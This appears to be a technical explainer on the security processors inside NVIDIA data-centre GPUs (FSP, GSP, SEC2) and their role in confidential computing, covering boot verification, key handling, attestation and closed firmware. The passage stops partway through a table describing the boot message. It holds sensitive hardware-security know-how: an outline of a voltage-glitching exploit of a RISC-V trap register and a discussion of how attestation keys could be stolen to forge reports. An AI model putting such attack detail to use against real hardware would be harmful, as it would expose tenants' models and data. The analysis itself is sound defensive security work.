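# The security processors inside NVIDIA GPUs: boot, keys, attestation and closed firmware in confidential computing

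## Why a confidential GPU needs processors of its own

GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) is an operating mode of NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors that protects code and data from the machine's owner while the GPU works on them. NVIDIA first offered the full mode on the H100, a Hopper-generation chip, and opened it to early users in July 2023. The later Blackwell and Rubin generations also have it, according to NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions*. The mode depends on a few small processors inside the GPU that check the chip's startup software, hold its secret keys and attest to its condition. They do none of the AI calculation. Most of their code is closed, because NVIDIA builds it into the chip or ships it without readable source.

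Suppose a company wants to run a language model it has trained on rented GPUs. A rival who copies the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, has the model. The company can encrypt the weights on disk and while they cross the network, but the GPU has to calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the weights end up readable in the memory of someone else's machine. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that customers' prompts have the same problem, and reports that the AI company Cohere now uses confidential computing to prevent both the cloud provider and Cohere itself from seeing its customers' data.

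Some GPU owners are strangers to the people who use their hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network run by the firm Manifold, in which outside providers supply the machines and the design has to keep model weights secret from them. At the other end of the market, NVIDIA launched a service called Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026 for developers of frontier models who rent dedicated servers from third-party clouds, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

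### What a confidential virtual machine protects

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software so that several tenants can share one server. The hypervisor, the program that runs them, can read all their memory, and so can any administrator who controls the hypervisor.

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) prevents the hypervisor from reading its private memory. The CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts what the CVM writes to that memory and decrypts it when the CVM reads it back. The hypervisor still schedules the CVM and can stop it. AMD implements CVMs with SEV-SNP and Intel with TDX. The hardware also detects tampering, including attempts to put old contents back into memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*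 (2026).

An older approach, Intel's SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, explains why NVIDIA did not build on it. Programmers have to split an SGX application into trusted and untrusted parts, and the trusted part cannot call the operating system or its drivers. A CVM can run the operating system, the NVIDIA driver and an unmodified application together.

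The CPU's protection covers only the CPU itself and the CVM's private memory. It does not extend to PCIe, the standard high-speed link between a processor and its plug-in devices. Devices normally use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without the CPU's help. Because the host's owner controls the devices, the CPU blocks them from the CVM's private memory.

This hardly matters for a disk or a network card, because the device never needs the plaintext. The CVM encrypts the data and leaves the ciphertext in a shared area of memory, the bounce buffer, where the device collects it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis from MLSys 2026, that a GPU is different because it has to compute on the data and therefore needs the plaintext in its own memory. So the GPU must be able to decrypt the data, and the CVM must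 have grounds for letting it.

Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer. With a suitable CPU, a Blackwell GPU can join the CVM's protected area directly and encrypt traffic on the PCIe link. The GPU must still hold keys and establish trust with the CVM first.

### The attacker

A threat model sets out what an attacker is assumed to be able to do and which attacks a design does not try to stop. The threat model for GPU-CC builds on the one for the CVM. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who has remote or physical access to the server and may control its boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices. They assume the attacker can also watch and alter traffic between the GPU and the CPU, write new firmware to the card, move a GPU from one CVM to another, or pull it out of its slot.

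The attacker can also reach the GPU through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in most servers that lets technicians administer the machine remotely. This controller has its own connection to the GPU. NVIDIA's documents describe defenses against an attacker with these powers.

| What the attacker may do | What the design sets against it |
| --- | --- |
| Read or change PCIe traffic | Encryption, with a tag on each message that exposes changes |
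| Record a valid message and send it again | Counters at both ends, so that an old message fails to decrypt |
| Write other firmware to the GPU | The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed |
| Return to an older signed version | A signed report of what is running, which the tenant can reject |
| Pass a used GPU to another tenant | A reset that wipes memory, registers and keys |
| Log in through the management controller | The GPU releases only basic health information |

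Denial of service is out of scope, since the owner of a server can always switch it off. The other exclusion, which covers some physical attacks, matters more. NVIDIA's current white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), promises protection against "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Its example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device that sits between two components and records the signals passing through. Gu and colleagues exclude opening the chip package to probe its wiring or memory, because they consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A 2023 NVIDIA blog post lists simply "physical attacks" among the threats covered, but the white paper's narrower wording is more reliable.

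Coverage also varies with the configuration. When a CVM uses all eight GPUs of a Hopper server, traffic between the CPU and GPUs is encrypted, but traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, is not. Blackwell encrypts both kinds of traffic.

The GPU's security also depends on the CVM, which holds the weights before the GPU does and has full authority to configure the card. An attacker who breaks into the CVM therefore does not need to break into the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in SEV-SNP and TDX. Even a GPU with no flaws of its own would be exposed to any of these weaknesses that the CPU's maker had not yet fixed.

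### Checking firmware, holding keys and proving state

Firmware is the low-level software that operates a device's hardware. In a GPU, much of it runs on microcontrollers, which are small self-contained processors inside the larger chip. An attacker who could replace that firmware could make the GPU decrypt the weights and send them back to the host. The CVM cannot rule this out by inspecting the GPU from outside, because the attacker controls the only link between them, so the check has to begin inside the GPU.

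The GPU checks firmware using a hash function and a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, and it is infeasible to find a second file with the same value. A digital signature ties that value to the holder of a key. NVIDIA computes the hash H(F) of a firmware file F and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. The GPU computes H(F) again from the file it received and uses the matching public key to check the signature. Anyone may know the public key, since it cannot be used to make signatures.

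Secure boot means that the GPU runs only firmware that passes this test. Each program checks the next before handing over control. The first program is the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. It serves as the root of trust, which users have to accept because no earlier program can check it. An attacker cannot rewrite the boot ROM, but NVIDIA cannot correct a mistake in it either.

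The GPU also needs keys that stay secret from the host, even though the host carries every message between the GPU and the CVM. A Diffie–Hellman exchange protects these keys if the host only eavesdrops. In its textbook form, both sides start from a public number g. The CVM picks a secret a and sends gᵃ, the GPU picks a secret b and sends gᵇ, and each can then compute gᵃᵇ (all modulo a large prime). An eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot feasibly compute it. But the host could also replace the messages, posing as the GPU to the CVM and as the CVM to the GPU, and share a key with each. To prevent this, the GPU must show that gᵇ comes from a genuine NVIDIA chip.

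The GPU needs a permanent secret to prove that it is a real NVIDIA device. The white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) says that NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture. A fuse is a tiny element on the chip that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a real NVIDIA device.

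Proving a GPU's identity is not enough, because a genuine GPU can be in the wrong state. The untrusted host turns on GPU-CC by writing the setting to a memory chip on the card and resetting the GPU, so it could also leave the mode off. It could also assign a GPU with outdated firmware. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*, a research post about an earlier version of the technology, lists this as an impersonation attack. Secure boot alone does not catch old firmware, because a version with a known vulnerability still carries a valid NVIDIA signature until it is revoked.

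Measured boot addresses this by recording hashes of the GPU's firmware and important settings as it starts. The GPU stores these hashes, called measurements, where later code can add to them but not overwrite them. The usual method replaces the stored value M with H(M ‖ x), the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement x, so the final value depends on every measurement and their order. Attestation then proves the record to a remote party. The GPU signs its measurements with a key that traces back to the secret in its fuses, and the tenant's software compares them with values NVIDIA has published. If they do not match, the company can withhold its weights.

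After these checks, the weights are stored in the Compute Protected Region (CPR), which takes up most of the GPU's memory and which the host cannot read in GPU-CC mode. Hardware firewalls block access to the CPR from PCIe and NVLink, and the compute engines cannot read or write outside it. Only the GPU's DMA engines can move data across the boundary, and the hardware forces them to encrypt any data that leaves.

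The weights are in plaintext inside the CPR. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on the theft of models from GPU memory, explains that the GPU reads the weights every time it runs the model, and that encrypting the memory would slow those reads too much. The GPU therefore relies on access control to keep the weights secret. Firmware sets up the firewalls during boot, before the PCIe link opens, so whoever controls that firmware can leave the firewalls open.

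### Origin in protected video memory

The CPR derives from the video protected region, which NVIDIA's GPUs can set aside for the decoded frames of copy-protected video. The display engine may read the frames and send them to the screen, but any other engine that reads from the region triggers a fault if it then tries to write outside it. As in confidential computing, the hardware may be protecting the data from the computer's owner.

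NVIDIA engineers say they asked whether the same technique could protect computation, and found that the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, already had most of the parts. New firmware closed off a region of memory and allowed only one microcontroller, SEC2, to copy data out of it, in encrypted form. They called the result Ampere Protected Memory, and Microsoft offered it on A100 GPUs in a limited preview in 2022.

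The mode kept data confidential but did not hide the code, and it protected neither from alteration, so an attacker might still make the GPU produce wrong answers. The preview also did not use CVMs. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list its virtual machines as "Trusted Launch" machines, which measure their own boot, and describe its GPU attestation as partial.

Hopper was meant to supply the rest, though the engineers recall requesting the necessary hardware features late in the H100's development. Gu and colleagues see evidence of this history in the finished system, which adds new protections to older components not designed for them. They argue that the resulting complexity gives attackers more targets and makes the system's security harder to reason about.

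The checks on firmware had developed separately. Nertney dates them from the V100, which authenticated its boot firmware. The T4 encrypted its firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, and some Ampere systems added an external chip to check whether firmware was still valid. Hopper brought the root of trust onto the GPU itself, along with measured boot. Encrypting firmware also hides it from independent reviewers, which makes these chips harder to assess today.

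### The reviewer's question

A system's trusted computing base is everything its security depends on. For the company renting the GPU, this includes the CPU's protection, the software inside the CVM, the GPU hardware and the firmware on the GPU's security processors. These processors are FSP, which boots first, GSP, which manages the chip, and SEC2, which decrypts incoming work. The trusted computing base excludes the host's operating system and hypervisor, which is the purpose of confidential computing.

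Outsiders can read some of this code. NVIDIA publishes the source of its Linux kernel driver and its attestation tools, and Cohere plans to open the software that serves its models so that auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. The source code below the driver is not public. Gu and colleagues had to infer what the security processors do by intercepting the driver's messages to them and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents, and they still could not determine which processor performs some of the tasks.

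Other researchers trust the GPU and build on it. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about how a model was trained or used, assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and correctly measures its own boot ROM and firmware. That assumption is reasonable in a paper on another subject, but a company about to hand over its model weights has to examine it, and to ask which code it must trust and what anyone outside NVIDIA can check about that code.

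## Identifying the processors: Falcon, its RISC-V successor, FSP, GSP and SEC2

The names FSP, GSP and SEC2 refer to roles, and NVIDIA has changed the hardware behind them between generations. An Ampere GPU has no FSP, and its chain of checks starts on SEC2, which then starts the GSP. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page describes a simpler arrangement for Hopper and Blackwell, in which the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and checks the GSP's first code itself. An NVIDIA engineer explained in a 2024 NVIDIA Developer Forums thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, that the H100 has all three processors as separate microcontrollers on one chip.

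| GPU generation | Security processors | Where the checks start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere (A100) | SEC2 and GSP | SEC2's boot ROM |
| Hopper (H100) | FSP, GSP and SEC2 | FSP's boot ROM, or a separate chip on boards that have one |
| Blackwell | FSP, GSP and SEC2 | As on Hopper, though the driver also contains a route that starts the GSP through SEC2 |

Over the same years, NVIDIA was replacing the Falcon, the microcontroller design it had used for nearly all such jobs. The H100's driver code and documents still use Falcon terminology.

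### The Falcon and its three modes

Falcon, short for "fast logic controller", is a small 32-bit processor that NVIDIA designed for its own chips, where it runs firmware for tasks such as starting the GPU and managing its power. NVIDIA estimates that it shipped about 3 billion Falcons over ten years, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), which summarizes a talk by NVIDIA's Frans Sijstermans.

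A Falcon keeps its instructions and data in separate internal memories. To start one, the driver resets it, has a small DMA engine copy in firmware from the server's or the GPU's memory, and then sets it running. Another hardware unit limits which outside memory the DMA engine can reach. Some Falcons also have a cryptography unit. Switchbrew's *TSEC* (2019), a page from a community site about the Nintendo Switch, describes one of these, the security coprocessor in NVIDIA's Tegra chips.

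NVIDIA began to restrict what third-party firmware could do with the Maxwell generation in 2014. An NVIDIA engineer announced the change in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, a message to the mailing list for Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Some parts of the chip would now respond only to Falcon firmware that NVIDIA had signed. The engineer said the restricted set was small, expected it to grow, and suspected that the decision would be unpopular.

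The restrictions grew into three modes, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page also calls privilege levels:

- Non-secure mode (level 0) gives code no special access to the chip.
- Light-secure mode (level 2) gives signed code some special access.
- Heavy-secure mode (level 3) gives signed code access to almost everything on the chip, and the host cannot inspect the code while it runs.

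The modes also differ in what checks the signature. The Falcon's own boot ROM checks heavy-secure code, so the host's CPU can safely deliver that code even if an attacker controls the host. The hardware does not check light-secure code, so heavy-secure code has to load it, verify its signature in software and start it.

A Falcon's mode depends on the code it is running, so one processor can move between modes. On an Ampere GPU, for example, the GSP normally runs the resource manager, GSP-RM, in light-secure mode. SEC2 needs its own light-secure software once the GPU is up, but neither the CPU nor GSP-RM has the privilege to load it. The driver therefore makes the GSP stop GSP-RM, run heavy-secure code that loads SEC2's software, and then return to GSP-RM.

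Under this scheme, NVIDIA's signature is the main barrier between an attacker and the chip, so a bug in any signed heavy-secure program can expose nearly everything. Researchers eventually defeated heavy-secure mode on the Tegra X1.

### The move to RISC-V

NVIDIA decided in 2016 to replace the Falcon with processors based on RISC-V. RISC-V is an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands), which any company may implement without paying a fee. According to RISC-V International, NVIDIA's first reason was that it needed 64-bit processors, and the Falcon handled only 32 bits. RISC-V also let NVIDIA add its own instructions and security features.

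NVIDIA calls the cores it designed NVRISCV. They sit inside a reusable block of hardware called Peregrine, which adds a DMA engine and security circuits. NVIDIA can put a 64-bit core in a Peregrine block, or a smaller 32-bit one where space on the chip is tight. More than 30 control and management applications run on these blocks and share startup code, an operating system and libraries. NVIDIA can therefore concentrate its security work on one body of code, but a flaw in that code could affect many processors on the same chip.

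Each NVIDIA chip now contains between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores, and the total number of cores shipped passed one billion in 2024. These figures come from *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025), a talk at the DEF CON security conference by Adam Zabrocki, who directs NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Most of the cores run video decoders, displays, memory controllers and the links between chips, and have nothing to do with confidential computing.

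#### Why the name Falcon survives

According to a short reply on the NVIDIA Developer Forums, RISC-V microcontrollers have replaced all the Falcons, but some of the terminology remains. The kernel documentation contains many examples of this. The Hopper driver, for instance, sends messages to the FSP through a "Falcon" message queue. The same documentation expands FMC, the name of the first changeable program on the GSP, as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code".

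The Falcon and RISC-V designs also overlapped. The kernel documentation on Falcon, which covers Ampere and earlier designs, describes a core that can run both Falcon and RISC-V code. The word "Falcon" in an H100 document therefore doesn't show that the chip contains the old core. An attack on an old Falcon also may not work on an H100. To establish that it does, a researcher would have to show that the H100 still has the particular hardware or firmware that the attack used.

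#### New protections in the hardware

NVIDIA added security features to the RISC-V design, and some later became part of the public standard. One is pointer masking, which makes the core ignore the upper bits of a memory address. Software can then store a small label in those bits and use it to detect when a program accesses memory that belongs to something else. Another, IOPMP, limits the memory that a DMA engine can reach. Without it, firmware confined to one region could use the DMA engine to copy data out of another.

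Reports of the 2025 talk differ on whether NVIDIA's products already have memory tagging and control-flow integrity. With memory tagging, the hardware compares a label on an address with a label on the memory itself. Control-flow integrity stops an attacker from redirecting a program to an instruction it should not reach. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* lists both as existing hardware features. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?*, a brief summary with an AI-written review, also treats both as built. But the speakers' own abstract presents them as what comes next, and Zabrocki's biography describes memory tagging as current work. The abstract is the better guide, so a reviewer should not assume that an H100 has either feature.

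### The separation kernel

A separation kernel is a small program that divides one processor among several other programs and keeps them apart. Each runs in a partition with its own share of memory and hardware. RISC-V International compares NVIDIA's separation kernel to a very basic hypervisor. It gives the example of a car's computer, where software that has passed the strictest safety certification can run in one partition and uncertified software in another.

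According to Security Point Break, NVIDIA signs each partition's configuration and the hardware enforces the boundaries. If the boundaries hold, reviewers can examine partitions separately. A reviewer concerned with a signing key has to study the kernel, the hardware and the partition that holds the key, but can spend less time on the processor's other software.

When several virtual machines share a GPU, each has its own partition on the GSP, and the separation kernel keeps one tenant's partition from interfering with another's. The GSP on Hopper also has separate partitions for attestation and for SPDM, the protocol that sets up the encrypted session.

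Isolation limits the damage from a bug only if an attacker cannot get through the kernel. Partitions must also exchange messages, and a partition that accepts false information from another can do harm even if the isolation holds. How well NVIDIA handles this depends on code that is not public.

### Firmware written in SPARK

Programmers usually write firmware in C, which is fast but does little to prevent memory errors. Suppose a loader has to copy n bytes into a 4,096-byte buffer, starting at position p in the buffer, and the programmer checks that p + n ≤ 4,096. On a 32-bit processor, sums wrap round to zero at 2³². An attacker can send p = 2³² − 100 and n = 200, values that ordinary tests may never try. The sum is then 100, which passes the check, and the loader writes outside the buffer.

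SPARK is a restricted version of the programming language Ada whose tools can prove that this kind of error never happens. The programmer states conditions that must hold before and after each piece of code, and the tools try to prove them for every possible input. In this example, the loader would fail the check because the tools could not prove that every byte lands inside the buffer.

AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* recounts how NVIDIA's security team asked what would happen if the company stopped using C, an idea that Daniel Rohrer, its head of software security, called "fairly heretical". In a three-month trial in late 2018, a small team converted nearly all the code of two programs to SPARK. One served as a root of trust for code on several other security processors, and the other resized protected regions of memory. NVIDIA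 began using SPARK in selected firmware in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than fifty developers trained in the language, up from five, and its SPARK work included GPU secure boot and firmware updates.

NVIDIA's teams use two strengths of proof. The weaker one shows that a program has no runtime errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or dividing by zero. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at NVIDIA, estimated that this alone rules out about 70% of common vulnerabilities. The stronger one shows that a program does what its specification requires. Cameron Buschardt, who designs an embedded operating system at NVIDIA, used it for critical parts of that system and found that the compiled code was almost identical to the C version and no slower.

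The difference matters for secure boot because a proof that firmware has no runtime errors does not show that it checks the signature with the right key or stops if the check fails. Proving those two behaviors requires the stronger kind of proof and a specification that includes them.

The proofs also do not cover C or assembly code that SPARK programs call. Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale* quotes NVIDIA's Marko Mitic as saying that SPARK proves that the call meets its conditions, but NVIDIA has to test what comes back because the other code offers no guarantees. The SPARK prover does not check whether a program can run out of memory or how long it takes to run. The time a cryptographic operation takes may reveal something about the key.

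It is less certain how much of NVIDIA's firmware has these proofs. Security Point Break describes the boot ROM and separation kernel as written in SPARK, and Conference Intel calls the kernel "formally verified". AdaCore sells SPARK tools and has an incentive to stress their success, but it credits NVIDIA only with writing "portions" of its boot ROMs in SPARK and formally verifying components of an isolation kernel. NVIDIA may have extended the work since 2022. But none of these accounts specifies which processors on which GPUs run the proven code, and outsiders cannot check the proofs without the source.

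### Glitching and the 2021 trap-vector study

Proofs about a program assume that the processor executes each instruction correctly. An attacker with physical access can try to break that assumption by glitching, which means briefly disturbing the chip at a carefully chosen moment. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, explains that a brief change in supply voltage can corrupt data or make a processor skip a security check. If the processor skips the instruction that rejects a bad signature, it may then run the attacker's firmware.

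Chip designers often defend against fault injection, the general term for such attacks, with sensors that reset the chip when the voltage looks wrong, or with firmware that repeats important checks. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list hardware countermeasures against fault injection among Hopper's security features. NVIDIA dates its first countermeasures to the Turing and Ampere generations. Neither source describes how they work or how strong an attack they can stop.

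*When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) recounts how NVIDIA researchers Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov set out to attack NVIDIA firmware written in SPARK. They translated the machine code into a more readable form with an extended version of the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra. Their work showed in 2021 that good firmware is not enough, because the weakness they found was in the RISC-V specification.

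When a RISC-V core meets an error, it interrupts its program and jumps to a piece of code called a trap handler. A register named MTVEC holds the handler's address. Firmware normally fills in this register soon after startup, but the RISC-V manual did not define what the register should contain before then. An attacker could use the gap as follows:

1. The core starts, and MTVEC still holds its undefined initial value.
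2. The attacker glitches the chip and causes an error before the firmware has set the register.
3. The core jumps to whatever address MTVEC happens to contain.
4. If the attacker controls what is stored at that address, the core runs the attacker's code with its highest privileges.

Matrosov and Zabrocki presented the work in *Glitching RISC-V chips* (2021) at DEF CON on August 8, 2021. Moy reports that Matrosov glitched an NVIDIA chip to exploit the weakness. Five days later NVIDIA published a vulnerability record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-1104* (2021). The record lists the RISC-V register as the affected product, and information disclosure, data tampering and denial of service as possible effects. It does not identify any GPU, so we cannot tell from it whether the H100 was ever vulnerable.

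Moy, who works on SPARK at AdaCore, considers the episode a success for the language because the attackers had to look beyond the software for a way in. That is fair, and a team inside NVIDIA probably had better access than most attackers would. But the SPARK proofs did not protect against the attack the team found. A tenant using an H100 in someone else's building therefore depends on the glitch countermeasures as well as the firmware, and in its threat model NVIDIA promises protection only against basic physical attacks.

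### What each processor does on a Hopper GPU

Most of what outsiders know about the division of work comes from Gu and colleagues. Besides the three security processors, the system has copy engines, which move data in bulk between the server and the GPU's memory. Some boards also have an external root of trust (EROT), a separate chip that checks the FSP's firmware.

| Component | Role | What can communicate with it | Where its code comes from |
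| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSP | Acts as the GPU's internal root of trust, checks the GSP's first code and gives access to device settings | NVIDIA's kernel driver | Boot ROM in the chip, then firmware from flash memory on the board |
| GSP | Initializes and manages the GPU, and negotiates session keys | NVIDIA's kernel driver only | Boot ROM in the chip, then GSP-FMC and GSP-RM from the driver package |
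| SEC2 | Verifies and decrypts commands and data from the CVM, and wipes memory | Kernel drivers and the CUDA library inside applications | Closed firmware, which the GSP starts in a step hidden from outsiders |
| Copy engines | Move data, encrypting it on the way out of the CPR and decrypting it on the way in | Kernel drivers and the CUDA library inside applications | Gu and colleagues describe only hardware |
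| EROT | Controls the board's flash memory and checks the FSP's firmware | Management systems outside the GPU's main link | Its own boot ROM, in a chip made by Microchip |

The FSP's settings include whether GPU-CC is on. The kernel documentation describes two values for each setting, one that applies now and one that the GPU stores for the next boot, so a tenant cannot rely on the stored value alone.

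The GSP has the broadest powers. Older drivers controlled an NVIDIA GPU by writing to its control registers, but current drivers send the GSP higher-level commands, which GSP-RM translates into register changes. RISC-V International says the GSP has full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Encrypting the driver's messages to the GSP would offer little protection if GSP-RM were malicious.

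SEC2 and the copy engines accept work from more places. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running general calculations on its GPUs, and the part of it that each application loads can open its own protected channels to SEC2 and the copy engines. Before SEC2 carries out the commands in such a channel, it checks that nobody has altered them. On Ampere, SEC2 also encrypted the data leaving protected memory. Gu and colleagues report that on Hopper it can decrypt and verify but cannot encrypt, while the copy engines have their own encryption hardware and handle transfers in both directions.

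The source of SEC2's firmware on Hopper is unclear. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's list of attestation measurements includes code that the driver package supplies to "engines such as security enclaves". SEC2 fits that description, but they do not name it in their slides.

The NVIDIA engineer on the forum calls the EROT, Microchip's CEC1736, the root of trust rather than the FSP, because it starts before the GPU and approves the FSP's firmware first. The FSP's boot ROM then checks the same firmware again. NVIDIA added the EROT because this chip controls the board's flash memory and every update to it, so it is well placed to check the memory's contents. It can also attest to those contents without involving the GPU.

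The double check reduces how much a tenant has to trust the EROT. A compromised EROT could stop the GPU from starting, or offer the FSP older firmware with a valid signature. It should not be able to make the FSP accept firmware that NVIDIA never signed, as long as the FSP's boot ROM verifies signatures correctly. On a board without an EROT, that boot ROM provides the only check.

### Which processor signs the attestation report

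NVIDIA's public material gives three different accounts of which processor handles attestation. According to Gu and colleagues, a 2023 NVIDIA conference talk assigns attestation to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2 and make SEC2 the only engine that can read the Device Identity Key (DIK), the secret in the GPU's fuses. In 2024, the engineer on the forum said that one partition on the GSP reads and writes the SPDM messages and a separate Attestation partition there signs them.

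Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the work between engines as its designs developed. The slides from the 2023 talk fit this. Their A100 diagram shows SEC2 and no FSP, while the H100 diagrams show the FSP and leave out SEC2, even though the H100 has one. The patents may describe an older arrangement, or they may cover several possible designs, as patents often do.

The GSP is the best-supported answer for Hopper, because the engineer was replying to a direct question about that generation. The GPU's certificates also support this answer, since Gu and colleagues link the device's identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM. The GPU then derives the Attestation Key (AK), which signs the reports, by combining the fused secret with measurements of the firmware. Another engine could still be involved. For example, the FSP or SEC2 could guard the fused secret while the GSP does the signing.

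Gu and colleagues conclude that the answer makes no difference to security, because the candidate engines all lie inside the trusted boundary. This is right for a tenant deciding whether to use a GPU today. The tenant checks the same signature against the same certificates whichever engine produced it. Compromising any one of the processors would also put the tenant's data at risk, since the FSP decides which code the GSP runs, the GSP can reach all of the GPU's memory, and SEC2 decrypts incoming work.

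Which processor holds the AK matters once someone finds a flaw in one processor and not the others. An attacker who takes over GSP-RM can probably read the data on that GPU. Stealing the AK is worse, because the attacker can then sign false reports and persuade new tenants that a compromised machine is safe. If the GSP holds the AK, only the separation kernel and its hardware boundaries protect it from GSP-RM. If the FSP holds it, the attacker has to break into a second processor. If SEC2 holds it, the attacker has more ways to reach it, because SEC2 accepts commands from ordinary applications.

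According to the engineer, the SPDM partition writes the message that the Attestation partition signs. An attacker who controlled the SPDM partition might therefore be able to get a valid signature on a false message without stealing the key. The Attestation partition could prevent this by comparing the message with the measurements in the GPU's protected registers, but the engineer does not say whether it does.

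A customer would face the same question if NVIDIA disclosed a serious flaw in SEC2's firmware. If SEC2 had no access to the AK, an attestation report could still help the customer identify the GPUs that had received the fix. If SEC2 signed the reports, an attacker who had exploited the flaw might be able to forge that evidence.

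## Tracing the boot chain from read-only code to the resource manager

When an NVIDIA data-centre GPU powers on, its security processors start in a fixed order, and each program must verify the next before handing over control. The sequence leads to GSP-RM, the resource manager that runs the rest of the chip. On Ampere, the driver has to start several of these programs, while on Hopper and Blackwell the driver sends the GPU one message and waits for a reply.

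Outsiders can read the driver's half of this exchange because NVIDIA supports confidential computing only with the open-source version of its Linux kernel modules. Gu and colleagues traced that driver as it started an H100. Two other open-source drivers, Nouveau and the newer Nova, also start these chips and are easier to follow. But Nouveau's Hopper code omits confidential computing, according to Skeggs (2025), in *[PATCH 52/60] drm/nouveau*, so it shows only an ordinary boot.

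### The Ampere sequence

An Ampere card keeps its startup firmware, the video BIOS, in a memory chip on the board. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page describes it as a series of images. One is a conventional PC BIOS, another contains the driver for the computer's startup screen, and two hold NVIDIA's secure firmware. The kernel developers don't know why there are two. The secure firmware includes FWSEC ("firmware security"), a heavy-secure program with a 3,072-bit RSA signature.

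The boot then runs as follows:

1. Code in the GPU's boot ROM reads the video BIOS and starts the first microcontrollers.
2. FWSEC runs on the GSP. It verifies and loads firmware for other microcontrollers, including SEC2 and the one that manages power, and they initialize the card.
3. The driver loads, finds FWSEC in the video BIOS and runs it again with a command called FRTS. This command sets aside a protected region of GPU memory and puts power-management data there. Only heavy-secure code can access the region.
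4. The driver gives SEC2 another heavy-secure program, the Booter. SEC2's boot ROM checks its signature and runs it.
5. The Booter verifies GSP-RM, loads it onto the GSP and starts it in light-secure mode.

FWSEC performs other tasks before the driver loads. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* page, it clears the GPU's memory so that error correction can work, and it helps set up the video protected region, from which NVIDIA later developed the CPR.

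The signature checks stop the driver from substituting its own firmware, but the driver can still choose what input to send. FWSEC reads its commands from a buffer that the driver fills, so an attacker who controls the driver could look for a command that FWSEC handles badly.

### The Hopper and Blackwell sequence

NVIDIA moved most of this work to the FSP in Hopper. The sequence below combines the Linux kernel documentation, what Gu and colleagues observed on an H100, and the order an NVIDIA engineer gave in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread on the GPU's root of trust.

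1. On boards with an EROT, this external chip starts first. It reads the FSP's firmware from flash memory and checks it.
2. The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware again and runs it.
3. The FSP writes a success value to a register that the driver can read.
4. The driver copies GSP-FMC and GSP-RM from its own package into the server's memory. It then sends the FSP a "Chain of Trust" message with the location of GSP-FMC.
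5. The FSP copies GSP-FMC, verifies its signature and starts it on the GSP.
6. GSP-FMC sets aside GPU memory for GSP-RM, copies it there, verifies it and starts it.
7. The GSP starts SEC2, in a step that outsiders cannot observe.

The tenant and the host's owner control different parts of the firmware. In GPU-CC mode the driver runs inside the CVM, so the tenant chooses which versions of GSP-FMC and GSP-RM to load. The FSP's firmware is in the board's flash memory, which belongs to the host's owner, though on boards with an EROT, the EROT controls updates. When a tenant installs a new driver, the GSP firmware changes but the FSP firmware stays at whatever version the owner has installed.

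The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the driver has to put both GSP images in shared memory, where the host can change them. If the FSP checked GSP-FMC there and copied it afterwards, the host could replace the genuine image between the check and the copy. Gu and colleagues describe the FSP as copying the image before it verifies the signature, and GSP-FMC as doing the same with GSP-RM. This order prevents the swap as long as the host cannot write to the copy.

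The GSP also has its own boot ROM, which runs before GSP-FMC. The public accounts do not explain how the FSP hands control to this ROM, or whether the ROM rechecks the signature on GSP-FMC.

### The Chain of Trust message

NVIDIA's (2026) Nova source code for the FSP defines every field of the message. It has two header words, followed by an 860-byte payload that is nearly all cryptographic material.

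| Field | Bytes | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 2 | 1 for Hopper, 2 for Blackwell |
| Size | 2 | Length of the payload |
| GSP-FMC address | 8 | Where the image is in the server's memory |
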